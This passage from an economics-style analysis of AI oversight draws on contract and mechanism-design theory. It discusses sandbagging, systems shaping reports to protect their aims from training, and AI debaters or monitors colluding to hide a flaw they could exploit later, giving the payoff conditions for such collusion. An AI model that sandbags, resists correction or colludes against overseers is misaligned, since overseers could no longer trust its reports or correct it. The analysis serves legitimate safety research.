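### Checking and understanding a description

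Maskin and Tirole's court can check whether an action is feasible. With AI systems, it is easier to show that an action is feasible than that it is not. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a system can hide an ability but cannot fake one. A system can prove that it can do something by doing it, at least if a trial is safe. But if it says that something is impossible, its failure to do it proves little. If that is a lie, a second system could expose it by showing how to do the task, if it is capable enough to find a way.

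Hiding an ability during a test is called sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues study a designer who tests a system and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable systems also share her aims more closely, she can do as well as if she knew both their abilities and their aims. If more capable systems share her aims less, which is the more dangerous case, their reports are useless to her, and she can do no better than give every system the same permissions.

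Even a true description may not help the overseer. In Maskin and Tirole's game, a description such as "low-ash coal" only has to identify an action, since the parties already know what the action is worth. Maskin's simpler game omits the description and assumes that the court can recognize the right good if the buyer complains.

An AI system's description would also have to make clear to the overseer what is at stake. Suppose a system tells a shop owner that a database update "relaxes write ordering". This is accurate, but she may not realize that a power cut could now erase the day's last orders. She can ask what the update means for her orders, but the answer is another report that she can check no better than the first. A second system could point out the danger and demonstrate it on a copy of the database. Without that demonstration, she has to choose between two explanations of something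 she doesn't understand.

### Why a system would report a gap

In one respect, AI systems are easier to motivate than buyers and sellers. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for AI agents may cost the designer nothing and have no upper limit, whereas a buyer can pay a fine only if he has the money. But training can change an AI system's aims, whereas a fine doesn't change a buyer's preferences. AISI notes that a system that knows it is being trained may want to avoid this change. It might then choose its reports to protect its current aims, even if they earn it a lower reward.

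A system must also notice the gap before it can report it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which an agent has less reason to gather information if the principal has both the right and the knowledge to overrule him. By analogy, close supervision could make an AI system less inclined to look for problems.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input might show that it shares the human's aims, since a misaligned system loses more by being overruled. They add that a misaligned system could exploit this by asking only when it already agrees with the human or has little to lose. Designers would therefore have to look at which questions a system asks, as well as how many.

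Bergemann and colleagues give an example in which one AI system does report truthfully on another. A human wants an action a to match a state θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A strong system sees θ but prefers the action θ + b. A weaker system, the monitor, cannot see θ but knows the strong system's bias b. The monitor is also biased and prefers θ + w. The human knows neither bias, only a limit on the size of w.

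The monitor reports a bias b̂, which determines the strong system's reward. For an action a between 0 and 1, the reward is −2b̂a, which cancels a bias of b̂. The human also permits two extreme actions, one far above this range and one far below it. She sets their rewards so that the strong system takes one of them only if the monitor's report was false.

For example, suppose b is 0.3, w is 0.1, and the upper extreme action is 1.8. If the monitor reports 0.3, the action equals θ, and the monitor's loss, the squared distance from its favorite action, is 0.01. If it reported 0.2, it would get θ + 0.1, which it prefers, except that the strong system would switch to 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.9. The monitor's expected loss would then be about 0.056, so it tells the truth. If the human knows that w is at most 0.1 in size, any upper extreme above about 1.56, with a matching lower extreme, would be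 enough to keep the monitor truthful.

Like the coin toss in the buyer and seller's game, the extreme action deters lies and never occurs in equilibrium. But a monitor that honestly underestimated the bias by 0.1 would cause it one time in ten, so the human must be able to tolerate it. The method also relies on both systems' payoffs depending on how close the action is to θ. The extreme action would not deter a debater whose payoff depended only on winning. And the monitor reports only a number whose meaning the human understood in advance, which is much easier than describing a situation she never imagined.

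### A dispute over the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention several complications to the robot's task that can help show what a judge could settle. The robot might have a deadline, the boxes might contain urgently needed medical equipment, or the vase might be sacred to the patients.

Suppose it is four o'clock, and a user has told a robot to carry 40 boxes across a hall by five. The direct route takes one minute per box but would break a vase. The detour avoids the vase but takes two minutes per box. The user judges a debate in which system A argues that she would want the detour and system B argues that she would want the direct route.

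| Claim in dispute | What the judge can do | Can she settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| A: The detour will meet the deadline. | Time one trip and multiply: 40 × 2 = 80 minutes, but only 60 remain. | Yes, A is wrong. |
| B: The boxes contain equipment that a hospital needs tonight. | Open a box and call the hospital. | Yes. |
| B: There is no way to save the vase and be on time. | Try any alternative that A suggests, such as moving the vase. | Only if an alternative works. |
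| A: The user would rather be late than lose the vase. | Consult her own preferences. | Yes, if she understands both losses. |
| A: Breaking the vase would make patients avoid the hospital for years. | Ask some patients what the vase means to them. | No, although she can learn whether it is sacred. |

The debate helps even when the judge could have checked a claim alone, because she might not have thought to call the hospital. It also helps with her own preferences by showing her the options. If somebody else were the judge, offering the user a choice between the vase and a sum of money could test what she says the vase is worth to her.

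The claim about the patients is harder to settle. Both systems could be sincere, and the judge will not know for years which is right. Protocols that narrow a dispute to one step would help if she could judge every step, but some steps here would concern how people react to an event without precedent. She may also be unsure how much a loss of trust would matter to her, since she has never experienced one.

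She can still compare the possible mistakes. If nobody needs the equipment tonight, the robot should take the detour, because it can finish the job tomorrow but cannot restore the vase. If a patient might die without the equipment, both mistakes are irreversible, and she has to decide without settling the dispute.

### Rules or dispositions?

If reports cannot settle such cases, designers could instead build agents that want to act well in them. Huang and colleagues argue that rules alone cannot close the gaps in a contract and that agents must care about each other's welfare. In their model, a mechanism can distinguish between groups of states but not between the states within a group. A group is "incontractible" if no single combination of actions is best in every state it contains.

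Let W*(ω) be the highest total payoff possible in state ω, and let W̄(M, ω) be the total in the best equilibrium that selfish agents can reach under mechanism M. Huang and colleagues define the cooperation gap as the expected difference,

Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W̄(M, ω)],

and prove that, under their assumptions, it is positive for every mechanism they allow. To close it, they propose prosocial agents, each of which maximizes uᵢ + λW, where uᵢ is its own payoff, W is the total, and λ measures how much it cares about the total.

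For example, suppose two agents earn 3 each if both work hard, but if one shirks, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A selfish agent shirks. A prosocial agent compares 3 + 6λ from working with 4 + 4λ from shirking, so it works if λ is more than one half.

Huang and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-5.4, in games where a contract could not depend on each agent's effort. They told selfish agents to maximize their own payoff and prosocial agents to maximize the group's. With an enforced contract, selfish agents reached the best joint outcome in 39% of Prisoner's Dilemma games, while prosocial agents reached it in nearly all games. In simpler games without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts was only 16 percentage points and not statistically significant.

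In a separate fishing simulation, the agents could revise their contract every month. When an enforced contract was provably inefficient, they revised it in only 12% of rounds. This is a bad sign for the hopeful argument, which depends on systems reporting when the existing terms no longer fit.

The best reply starts with the theorem's assumptions. Huang and colleagues assume that every mechanism they allow has states in which no best outcome is an equilibrium, and a gap follows almost immediately. They also require a mechanism to create the same game in any two states it cannot distinguish. Moore and Repullo's game does not, because the buyer's preferences change with the quality even though the rules stay the same. The theorem therefore excludes the kind of mechanism on which the hopeful argument depends. Huang and colleagues answer Maskin and Tirole by pointing out that other economists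 dispute the assumption that parties can commit not to renegotiate. That is a serious objection, but it doesn't prove that every mechanism fails.

The reply is weaker when effort is hidden, as it is in these experiments. A message game cannot reveal past effort that no longer affects what anyone wants or can prove. In such cases, a good disposition could help even though no report would.

Contracts also helped more in the experiments than the comparison between selfish and prosocial agents suggests. Models instructed to be neither selfish nor prosocial reached the best outcome in 9% of Prisoner's Dilemma games without a contract and in 87% with an enforced one. They also reached it in 89% of games with an agreement that nobody enforced, so the discussion may have mattered more than the penalties. The prosocial agents' success mainly shows that models can follow an instruction to maximize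 the total when they can see the payoffs.

Outside such games, an agent may not know which action is best for everyone. Huang and colleagues' proof that prosocial agents can close the gap assumes that the agents have the information to identify that action. A well-meaning robot may still break the vase if it doesn't know the vase is sacred. A good disposition removes the motive to lie about what people want, but someone still has to find out what they want.

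A single selfish agent can also make cooperation among prosocial agents collapse, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, and four of the five models behaved almost selfishly without a contract or an instruction to be prosocial. Agents would therefore need some way to verify each other's dispositions. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents might inspect each other's code, which would be closer to hard evidence than a promise to cooperate.

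## What if the parties can renegotiate the punishments?

Huang and colleagues' answer to the irrelevance theorem depends on renegotiation, in which the parties replace the outcome the game prescribes with one they both prefer. The theorem assumes that the parties can commit not to renegotiate. If everyone tells the truth, they lose nothing by this commitment, because the game ends in an efficient outcome and no change could benefit both. But after a lie or a false challenge, the game may prescribe an outcome that is bad for both parties, and they would rather agree on something else.

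### Why the games punish both sides

When two reports conflict, a court can't tell who is lying. If it took money from one party and gave it to the other, whoever expected to receive the money would have a reason to provoke a conflict. Moore and Repullo's games therefore punish both parties after some conflicts. In the buyer and seller's game, if the buyer refuses the counter-offer, both pay 9 to a third party and the coin toss may leave the good with the seller.

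If quality is high, the two of them then have −11 between them, although they could have kept their money and traded a good worth 14. Tearing up the contract at this point would make them 25 better off. Suppose they do so and split the gain evenly:

| After the buyer refuses | High quality: buyer | High quality: seller | Low quality: buyer | Low quality: seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They obey the contract | −2 | −9 | −4 | −9 |
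| They renegotiate | 10.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

A buyer who lied about a high-quality good now refuses the counter-offer, since accepting it would leave him with −1. The seller expects 3.5 from challenging him and 10 from letting the lie stand, so she doesn't challenge. The buyer therefore always announces "low", and the seller has no reason to make her effort because she gets 10 whatever the quality.

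The result depends on what the parties can renegotiate. Suppose the third party has already collected the fines, so the buyer and seller can bargain only over the good, and only if the coin toss leaves it with the seller. Refusing a counter-offer is then worth three-quarters of the good's value to the buyer, or 10.5 if quality is high and 7.5 if it is low. He would refuse a counter-offer at 6 in both cases, so it no longer separates them. At 3, accepting is worth 11 if quality is high and 7 if it is low, so he would accept only if quality is high. With that counter-offer and a fine of 12, the game works again.

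If the parties can also cancel the fines, no price or fine will make this game work. The seller needs at least 10 to make a challenge worthwhile, which leaves a lying buyer with at most 4 of the good's 14, less than the 10.5 he can get by refusing.

### How a fine to a third party unravels

Maskin and Tirole identify the same weakness in their own game. In that game, a challenged party pays P to the challenger, who must pay 2P to a third party if the challenge fails. If the two can renegotiate, they will write a new contract instead of paying 2P to an outsider, and the challenged party will presumably get part of the money. He may then want the challenge to fail even when it is valid.

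In the coal example, let P be 100, and suppose the plant's owner challenges a mine's owner who has swapped the two kinds of coal. Without renegotiation, the mine's owner digs at a cost of 20 rather than pay 25, and digging exposes his lie. With renegotiation, paying still costs him 5 more than digging, but it makes the challenge fail, so the plant's owner could lose 200. If they agree not to pay the third party and split the 200 they save evenly, the mine's owner gains 100.

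Renegotiation also exposes an honest owner to false challenges. When forecast B is true and he says so, only the net penalty of 100 deters the plant's owner from a false challenge that would get her the low-ash coal for free. With renegotiation, she receives 100 from him, gives 100 back as his share of the avoided fine, and keeps coal worth 100. Accepting his announcement would earn her only 25, so she prefers to challenge it even though she knows it is true.

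### What survives renegotiation

Maskin and Moore work out what contracts can achieve if nobody can prevent renegotiation. They take the renegotiation process as given and describe it with a function h, which depends on such things as the parties' bargaining strength and outside opportunities. If the game prescribes outcome a in state θ, the parties end up with h(a, θ).

They assume that everyone can predict h once the state is known, that h(a, θ) is always efficient, and that it never leaves anyone worse off than a would. The first two assumptions are strong, but dropping them would generally help the designer, because the parties would have more to fear from a conflict if bargaining sometimes failed or its result were uncertain. Bargaining that splits the gains evenly and take-it-or-leave-it offers both fit the assumptions.

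A game then implements a rule only if its equilibria give the right outcomes after h has replaced every outcome in the game, including those off the equilibrium path. A threat therefore works only if the outcome that replaces it is still bad for the party it is meant to deter.

Renegotiation can also destroy the preference reversal that a test needs. In one of Maskin and Moore's examples, a rule prescribes *a* in one state and *b* in another. One person prefers the prescribed outcome in each state, so the game lets her choose between them. But *b* is inefficient in the first state, and the parties may replace it with a third outcome, *c*, which she prefers to *a*. She then chooses *b* in both states. The game would still work if they replaced *b* with *a*, so a designer has to know which outcome the parties would agree on.

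Maskin and Moore conclude that losing the punishments is typically the more serious problem. This is true of the buyer and seller's game, because a new counter-offer could restore the test but nothing could restore the fines.

### A ceiling on the seller's reward

No other game does better for this buyer and seller if they are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average amount they receive. Let p_H and p_L be the total the buyer pays in equilibrium when quality is high and when it is low, respectively. The seller's effort costs her 3, so she makes the effort only if p_H − p_L is more than 3.

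Consider what happens if the buyer plays as he would with low quality while the seller plays as she would with high quality. Whatever the game prescribes, we can describe it as trade at some price p₁ with probability λ, and otherwise no trade and a payment of p₀. If it prescribes no trade, they renegotiate, and the buyer pays a further 7 for a high-quality good or 5 for a low-quality one. On average he therefore pays

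high quality: λp₁ + (1 − λ)(p₀ + 7),

low quality: λp₁ + (1 − λ)(p₀ + 5).

When quality is high, the buyer must not gain by playing as if it were low, so p_H can be no more than the first amount. When quality is low, the seller must not gain by playing as if it were high, so p_L can be no less than the second. Subtracting one from the other gives

p_H − p_L ≤ 2(1 − λ) ≤ 2.

Any contract can add at most 2 to her pay, and her effort costs 3. She would get the same extra 2 without a contract, since they would then trade at 7 or 5. More generally, Maskin and Moore say the seller can get at most "fifty cents of every dollar" of benefit she gives the buyer. The limit is half because the two split the gain from bargaining evenly. A seller who could take more than three-quarters of the gain from any bargain would make the effort even without a contract.

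This also rules out the price-naming game. If the seller asks for 13, the buyer can refuse and then bargain the price down to 7. Because refusing is no longer final, his threat to refuse can be credible.

After renegotiation, two risk-neutral parties always share the same total in a given state, so their game becomes zero-sum, like a debate. Maskin and Moore prove that the conditions behind the ceiling are then sufficient as well as necessary, so a contract can achieve any outcome they allow. Non-forcing contracts leave trading to the parties and only attach payments to what they do. Serrano (2004) finds that such contracts fail as full implementation exactly when they go outside Maskin and Moore's limits, because undesirable equilibria appear.

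### When there are many possible goods

The example so far is a hard case because the seller's effort benefits only the buyer. Suppose instead that the buyer spends 3 on preparations that raise the good's value to him from 10 to 14. A contract for delivery at a fixed price now works well, because the buyer keeps the whole increase of 4 and renegotiation does no harm when delivery is efficient.

But this contract has to name the good. Suppose there are n possible goods, only one of them will turn out to be useful, and each is equally likely to be the one. If the contract names one of them in advance, it names the right good with probability 1/n. Otherwise the parties must renegotiate, and the buyer keeps only half of the increase. His expected return from preparing is

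4 × 1/n + 2 × (1 − 1/n) = 2 + 2/n.

With one good, the return is 4. With two it is 3, just enough to cover his cost, and with three or more he doesn't prepare. As the number of goods grows, the return approaches 2, which is what he would get without a contract.

Letting one of the parties choose the good later doesn't solve the problem. If the buyer may name any good at a price of 6, he might demand a gold-plated one that is worth 20 to him and costs the seller 30 to make. Neither expects her to make it, and she pays him to accept the useful good instead. If they split the gain from renegotiating evenly, he ends up with 26 if he prepared and 24 if he didn't, before subtracting the cost of preparing. If the seller may choose, she can threaten to deliver something cheap and worthless, and the buyer's payoff is then 1 if he prepared and −1 if he didn't. In both cases the threatened outcome is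 the same whether or not he prepared, so preparing adds only 2 to his payoff.

Ilya Segal's *Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999) showed more generally that if the parties are risk-neutral and cannot commit not to renegotiate, the benefit of even the best message game falls towards zero as the number of possible goods grows. Roughly, when the parties disagree about which good is right, the court has little chance of ordering the right one, and the parties will bargain over whatever it orders. In *Foundations of incomplete contracts* (1999), Hart and Moore answered Maskin and Tirole with a related model, which they present as the rigorous foundation that critics said incomplete-contract theory lacked.

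This is a serious reply to the irrelevance theorem, but it attributes the problem to renegotiation and the number of goods rather than to difficulty describing the goods in advance. The buyer and seller in the example could describe all n goods in advance and would still do no better. The result holds in the limit as the number of goods grows, so it doesn't show that contracts are useless when only a few goods are possible.

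Renegotiation can make it more important to describe actions in advance. Maskin and Tirole construct two states that differ only in the names of the actions and in how the parties feel about an inefficient action. The parties want an insurance agreement that prescribes the same efficient action in both states. If they can describe that action in advance, the contract can require it. If they can't, a game can use the inefficient action to tell the states apart, but only if the parties would have to carry it out. If they can renegotiate it instead, the game can no longer tell the states apart, and the agreement becomes impossible.

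### Can the parties tie their own hands?

Maskin and Tirole question the assumption that rational people cannot prevent renegotiation. People who set up irrevocable trusts already sign away the right to change their minds. The usual answer is that a court acts only when somebody sues, so nobody stops two parties who agree to cancel their contract. But the parties could register the contract publicly and play the game in front of an arbitrator, as sometimes happens in labor negotiations.

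The parties could still sign a second contract to undo the first. Maskin and Tirole suggest a clause under which either party can produce evidence of a second contract, have it declared void and collect a large penalty from the other. Suppose the second contract would earn each party 12 and the penalty is 500. Once both had signed, each would rather report the other than keep the agreement, so neither would risk signing. If the parties' moves leave a record, this clause can make the arbitrator unnecessary.

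Hart found a loophole using a middleman. If the buyer and seller want to trade more than their contract allows, the seller can sell to somebody else, who then sells to the buyer. Neither sale is a second contract between the original parties. Banning all dealings with outsiders would close the loophole but would also stop legitimate business. Maskin and Tirole would therefore impose the ban only after someone has deviated, as a further punishment.

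These proposals show that a legal system could support a commitment not to renegotiate, but Maskin and Tirole accept that renegotiation is "both important and pervasive" in practice. They object that economists assume it without explaining why rational parties permit it. Maskin and Moore themselves disagree about commitment, and a footnote in their joint paper refers readers to Maskin's case for it and to Moore's rebuttal with Hart.

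The parties can also commit to limit renegotiation without ruling it out. *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (Hart and Moore 2004) treats a contract as a list of outcomes. The parties commit not to consider anything off the list, but bargain freely over what is on it. This commitment can protect an investment by ruling out outcomes that one party might use as a threat. It can't support Moore and Repullo's game, which needs an inefficient outcome to remain in force while a better one is available.

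### Fines that take the form of a lottery

One way to keep the parties from renegotiating a punishment away is to make it a fine owed to a third party who insists on being paid. Maskin and Moore describe a game in which the seller announces the quality. If she says "low", they trade at 10. If she says "high", the buyer either pays 14 or challenges her. If he challenges, there is no trade and he owes the third party 8. Afterwards the buyer and seller may bargain over the good as they like.

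If quality is high, challenging leaves the buyer with 7 − 8 = −1, so he pays the 14 and gets 0. If it is low, paying 14 leaves him with −4 and challenging leaves him with 5 − 8 = −3, so he challenges. The seller then gets 5 from the bargain instead of the 10 she would have got by telling the truth. The game still works if the parties renegotiate over the good, because the third party has no reason to give up his 8, although he might make a side deal with the buyer or the seller.

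Maskin and Tirole's Theorem 3 does not need the third party. It assumes the parties are at least slightly risk-averse, meaning they dislike a gamble even if it costs them nothing on average. A party whose challenge fails pays the other party a random fine, which may be negative. The gamble hurts the challenger without making the recipient better off, so some value is lost even though all the money stays between them.

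Suppose the plant's owner has the utility function u(w) = −e^(−0.01w), where w is her wealth. Economists say that she has constant absolute risk aversion of 0.01. This is fairly mild, since she would pay only about 0.50 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 10. If her fine is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 200, it is as bad for her as a certain loss of

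0.01 × 200² / 2 = 200.

If the mine's owner is risk-neutral, he gains nothing on average from receiving the fine, so he no longer has any reason to make a valid challenge fail. The fine is still as bad for her as the old fine of 2P.

The parties might renegotiate the lottery before it takes place. If her challenge is valid, she refuses to cancel it, because she expects the lottery to make him expose his own lie. If her challenge is false, both would like to cancel the lottery and share the 200 they save. With an even split, her cost falls to 100, which is too little to deter her in the coal example. She would have the 100 he paid her and coal worth 100, minus the cost of 100, which leaves her with 100 instead of the 25 she would get by accepting. A riskier lottery can still deter her, because the cost rises with the square of the standard deviation. At a standard deviation of 400, the cost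 is 800, and she ends up with −200 even after sharing the saving.

The lottery must take place immediately and automatically when a challenge fails, so that the parties have no time to renegotiate. Hart suggested that a party might buy insurance against the lottery. Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties could keep the details of the randomizing device secret, so that no insurer would know what it was covering. Maskin and Moore disagree with each other about whether such a lottery is practical.

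One reason for doubt is how large the sums could be. In the buyer and seller's game, a lottery could replace the payment of 8 to the third party. If the buyer's risk aversion is 0.01, the lottery's standard deviation would have to be 40, and about one time in 44 the buyer would owe more than 80 in a dispute over a good worth at most 14. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that small penalties would be enough, as in their first theorem, but they don't prove it.

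Theorem 3 still weakens the pessimistic results considerably. It also requires the contract to be renegotiation welfare-neutral, which extends welfare neutrality to states that look alike only after renegotiation. Maskin and Tirole show that efficient contracts in Segal's model generally meet this condition. Segal's conclusion therefore depends on the parties being exactly risk-neutral. In theory, slight risk aversion reverses it, if the parties can afford the gambles and nobody interferes with the randomizing device.

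### Commitment in AI oversight

Economists developed these results for contracts between people, and applying them to AI oversight is an inference. An ordinary debate is zero-sum, so the debaters have nothing to renegotiate. But a win is worth the same to them in every state, so they lack something that helps a buyer and seller even when those two renegotiate everything. The buyer and seller bargain over a good whose value depends on the state, so the price can still be 7 when quality is high and 5 when it is low.

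Some designs for AI oversight punish both sides, as Ben-Porath and Lipman's game would after a false challenge. If two AI systems played that game in training, committing to the punishments would be easier than in a contract, because a program applies the rewards before anyone can bargain. Since the developer gives up nothing when he grants a reward, he also has no reason to regret giving both systems a low one. He can act as the third party who collects the fines, and unlike a third party to a contract, he gains nothing from them.

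A developer who sometimes fails to apply a penalty in training can also compensate by making it larger. In the buyer and seller's original game, the fine of 9 had to average more than 8 to deter lying, so waiving it more than one time in nine would make lying profitable.

Punishments that affect the real world are harder to carry out. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a software patch is safe, and the overseer has promised to discard the patch if the debate is inconclusive. If she uses the patch, she gains 100 if it works and loses 400 if it is faulty. From past experience, she thinks it has a 90% chance of working. Using it is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50 on average, and discarding it is worth 0, so she is tempted to use the patch despite her promise.

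If she regularly breaks the rule, a system with a faulty patch can aim for an inconclusive debate instead of trying to win. More of the patches in such debates will then be faulty, so her estimate of 90% will no longer be accurate. Once more than one in five are faulty, using them does her more harm than good.

If the system cares only about its reward, she can use the patch and still punish the system with a low reward. This doesn't work if the system wants the patch used regardless of its reward, for example because the patch contains a hidden flaw that the system could exploit later. Discarding the patch is then the only punishment that matters to the system, so the commitment is hardest to keep in the cases where it is most needed.

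Bergemann and colleagues' method for getting one AI system to report another's bias has the same problem. In the example with a bias of 0.3, a false report of 0.2 leads the strong system to take the extreme action 1.8 one time in ten. This action hurts both the human and the monitor, so the human would want to block it when the time comes. If she did, the strong system would choose the nearest permitted action, 1, and the monitor's expected loss from lying would fall from about 0.056 to 0.0003. The monitor loses 0.01 by telling the truth, so it would lie if it expected her to block the extreme action.

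An overseer is in one way worse placed than a party to a contract, because she can make an exception to her own rule without anyone's consent. Renegotiating a contract requires both sides to agree, so a party who benefits from the original terms can refuse. The nearest equivalent of a registered contract would be for the overseer to give the decision to someone else, such as an outside body that must approve a system's release, or to a program that she cannot override in the moment. A developer who has spent heavily on a model has the most to lose by scrapping it after a failed test, so he has the most reason to set up such an arrangement before he knows the result.

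The lottery in Theorem 3 does not carry over to AI training. Reinforcement learning usually trains a system to maximize its expected reward, and a random fine with a mean of zero leaves that unchanged, however large its standard deviation. The designer could make the system behave as if it were risk-averse by training it on −e^(−0.01x) instead of the score x. But subtracting a fixed amount of reward would then achieve the same thing as the lottery more simply. The system's attitude to risk after training may also differ from the one he intended.

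AI agents that buy and sell on people's behalf face the original renegotiation problem. Their contracts involve real money and goods, so the agents or their owners will want to cancel any punishment that would waste either.

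## What if the agents cooperate against the designer?

Players can renegotiate once the game has prescribed an outcome. They can also agree beforehand on which messages to send, so that the game never prescribes an outcome they dislike. *Collusion, renegotiation and implementation* (Baliga and Brusco, 2000) calls an agreement about messages interim collusion and treats renegotiation as collusion after the event.

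The buyer and seller have little reason to collude. With a high-quality good, their combined payoff is 14 whether the buyer tells the truth and pays 14 or lies and pays 10, so a lie that the seller doesn't challenge only moves 4 from her to him. Collusion benefits a pair when somebody outside it bears the loss, such as a client or a person who oversees AI systems.

### How silence pays

Suppose two contractors have each done a faulty job for a client who cannot judge the work. Each earns 10 by claiming that the job is sound and nothing by admitting the fault. The contractors can recognize each other's faults, so the client lets each challenge the other's claim. A contractor caught in a false claim keeps the 10 but pays the client a fine of 15, and the client gives the challenger 5. If both have lied, the payoffs are these, with A's first:

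| | B stays silent | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 10, 10 | −5, 15 |
| **A challenges** | 15, −5 | 0, 0 |

Each does better by challenging, whatever the other does. A contractor who expects a challenge admits the fault, because lying would earn 10 − 15 = −5. The game therefore works if each contractor acts alone. But every challenge costs the pair 10, since they pay the client 15 and get back only 5. If both lie and neither challenges, they earn 10 each.

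Giving the challenger the whole fine would not solve the problem. The contractors could agree to lie and challenge each other, and their fines of 15 would cancel out.

If the contractors meet only once, something has to hold them to the agreement, because either can gain 5 by breaking it. Working together repeatedly may be enough. Suppose that after each job there is a probability δ of another, and that breaking the agreement ends it for good. Staying silent is then worth 10/(1 − δ) to each contractor, while a challenge brings 15 once. They stay silent if δ is at least one-third.

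### What side agreements can do

Baliga and Brusco use strong perfect equilibrium, a stricter standard than subgame perfection. It requires that, at every point of the game, no group of players can make all its members strictly better off by changing their strategies together. The contractors' mutual challenges fail this standard.

However, Baliga and Brusco prove that when two players can renegotiate, any rule that survives renegotiation also survives collusion. Renegotiation already makes every outcome efficient, so no joint change of messages can benefit both players. The theorem doesn't help the contractors' client, because it assumes that money moves only between the two players, and the contractors are taking money from the client.

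With three or more players, some can cooperate against the rest. In Baliga and Brusco's game, the players announce the state in turn, and anyone may contradict the first player. Another player then serves as the test agent, as in Moore and Repullo's game. If the test supports the challenger, she very probably receives everything there is to share; otherwise, the last player very probably does.

Two players could try to exploit this by tossing a coin to decide who makes a false challenge and who confirms it. Each would have an almost even chance of receiving everything. Baliga and Brusco therefore make the first player bet on the test agent's choice, and let his bet largely determine who receives the goods. The first player is always worse off when the game reaches this stage, so he has no reason to take part in the scheme.

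The last player can be an outsider who knows nothing about the state and whose only role is to receive money, as a "money dump". Baliga and Brusco find that adding a third party lets a contract implement more rules even when the players can collude, although Hart had suggested that collusion could undermine such contracts. Baliga and Sjöström, in *Contracting with Third Parties*, also use an outsider to solve the hold-up problem. This works because a fine only moves money from one person to another, so there is nothing to renegotiate.

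These results depend on what the players can promise each other. Baliga and Brusco assume that nobody can enforce a promise to pay later for a message sent now, perhaps because the designer controls the courts and declares such promises void.

Maskin and Moore's game with a third party can fail if the buyer and the third party collude. A buyer who challenges the seller's announcement owes the third party 8 and then bargains over the good. Suppose the quality is high and the third party promises to return 6 of the 8. The buyer gains 7 from the bargain and loses only 2 on the fine, so he challenges a true announcement and ends up with 5 instead of 0. The third party keeps 2. The seller would get only 7 if challenged, so she announces "low" instead and sells at 10. She gets 10 whatever the quality, so she no longer has a reason to make the effort.

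If nobody can enforce the promise, the third party will keep all 8. The buyer foresees this and pays the 14. Baliga and Brusco accept that implementation is "much more difficult" when players can write enforceable side contracts.

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort study that harder case. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (1997) points out that standard theory assumes that side agreements are unenforceable or that the designer can prevent them at no cost. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000) drops this assumption for a government deciding how much of a public good to provide. Each of two citizens knows privately whether he values the good highly, and if one does, the other is more likely to as well.

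If the citizens act alone, even a slight correlation lets the government learn both valuations at no cost, by making each citizen's tax depend on the other's report. The economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean had proved this for auctions. In Laffont and Martimort's model, the citizens can also sign a side contract that sets what each will report and compensates whichever one loses as a result. The government can still design a scheme in which they gain nothing from such a contract, but it generally has to provide an inefficient amount of the good.

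The loss nearly disappears when the citizens' valuations are almost perfectly correlated. The valuations then rarely differ, so the government can refuse to provide anything when the citizens' reports differ. This breaks up the collusion and seldom means giving up a worthwhile project. The government also benefits because joining a coalition doesn't reveal one citizen's valuation to the other, so they must find a side contract that both will follow honestly.

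### Why a zero-sum debate seems immune

Two AI debaters appear unable to both gain from colluding. If one wins, the other loses, so any plan that raises one debater's expected reward lowers the other's, and the debater whose reward would fall has no reason to agree.

Repeated meetings don't change this. Irving and colleagues consider systems that remember earlier debates and conclude that the best strategy is still to treat each debate as separate. The contractors could sustain their silence because it gave them something extra to share, but players in a series of zero-sum games never have anything extra to share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also define prover-estimator debate as a zero-sum game, so it keeps this protection.

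*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument requires both debaters to be honest when each plays its best response to the other. This condition covers only deviations by one debater at a time, which is enough in a zero-sum game because no joint deviation can benefit both.

Kovařík and Carey warn that without zero-sum rewards, debaters would have reasons to work together, possibly at the expense of accuracy. Some researchers nevertheless give up zero-sum rewards. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) argues that competition leads debaters to present fake evidence or sound overconfident to mislead the judge. It instead has debaters fill gaps in each other's arguments and point out weaknesses on both sides, while a program checks that their quotations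 match the source exactly.

Instructing the systems to cooperate and checking their quotations could help if they make honest mistakes. But if both try to hide the same flaw, the instruction removes the reward for exposing it, and checking quotations cannot reveal a flaw that neither mentions.

### Benefits outside the verdict

The zero-sum argument counts only the reward for winning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* makes the general point that a debater can often choose among several winning arguments, so a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the debater pursues. If both debaters want something besides the verdict, their total payoff is no longer fixed.

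Suppose two systems debate whether a software patch is safe, and both know of a hidden flaw. Winning is worth 1 and losing −1. If only one system reveals the flaw, it wins. If both or neither do, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0. Now suppose that both systems could use the flaw later, and that this is worth g to each if nobody reveals it:

| | B stays silent | B reveals the flaw |
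|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | g, g | −1, 1 |
| **A reveals the flaw** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If g is 0, the game is zero-sum and each system does better by revealing the flaw. If g is between 0 and 1, both would do better if both stayed silent, but either could gain by revealing the flaw. If g is at least 1, silence is an equilibrium. Mutual disclosure is also an equilibrium, but both systems do worse under it.

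If the systems meet repeatedly, a much smaller benefit is enough. Let δ again be the probability of another debate, and suppose that one disclosure ends the cooperation. Silence is worth g/(1 − δ), and revealing the flaw brings 1 once, so silence is an equilibrium if

g ≥ 1 − δ.

With a 90% chance of another debate, g only needs to be 0.1. Irving and colleagues' reassurance about repeated debates therefore depends on g being exactly zero.

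For the flaw to stay hidden, both systems must also gain from it. If A gains but B doesn't, B reveals the flaw and wins. This is a good reason to choose debaters with different aims, but the standard proposal does the opposite. Irving and colleagues suggest training through self-play, and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes debate as training a model to beat a copy of itself, so a model with a hidden aim would face an opponent with the same aim.

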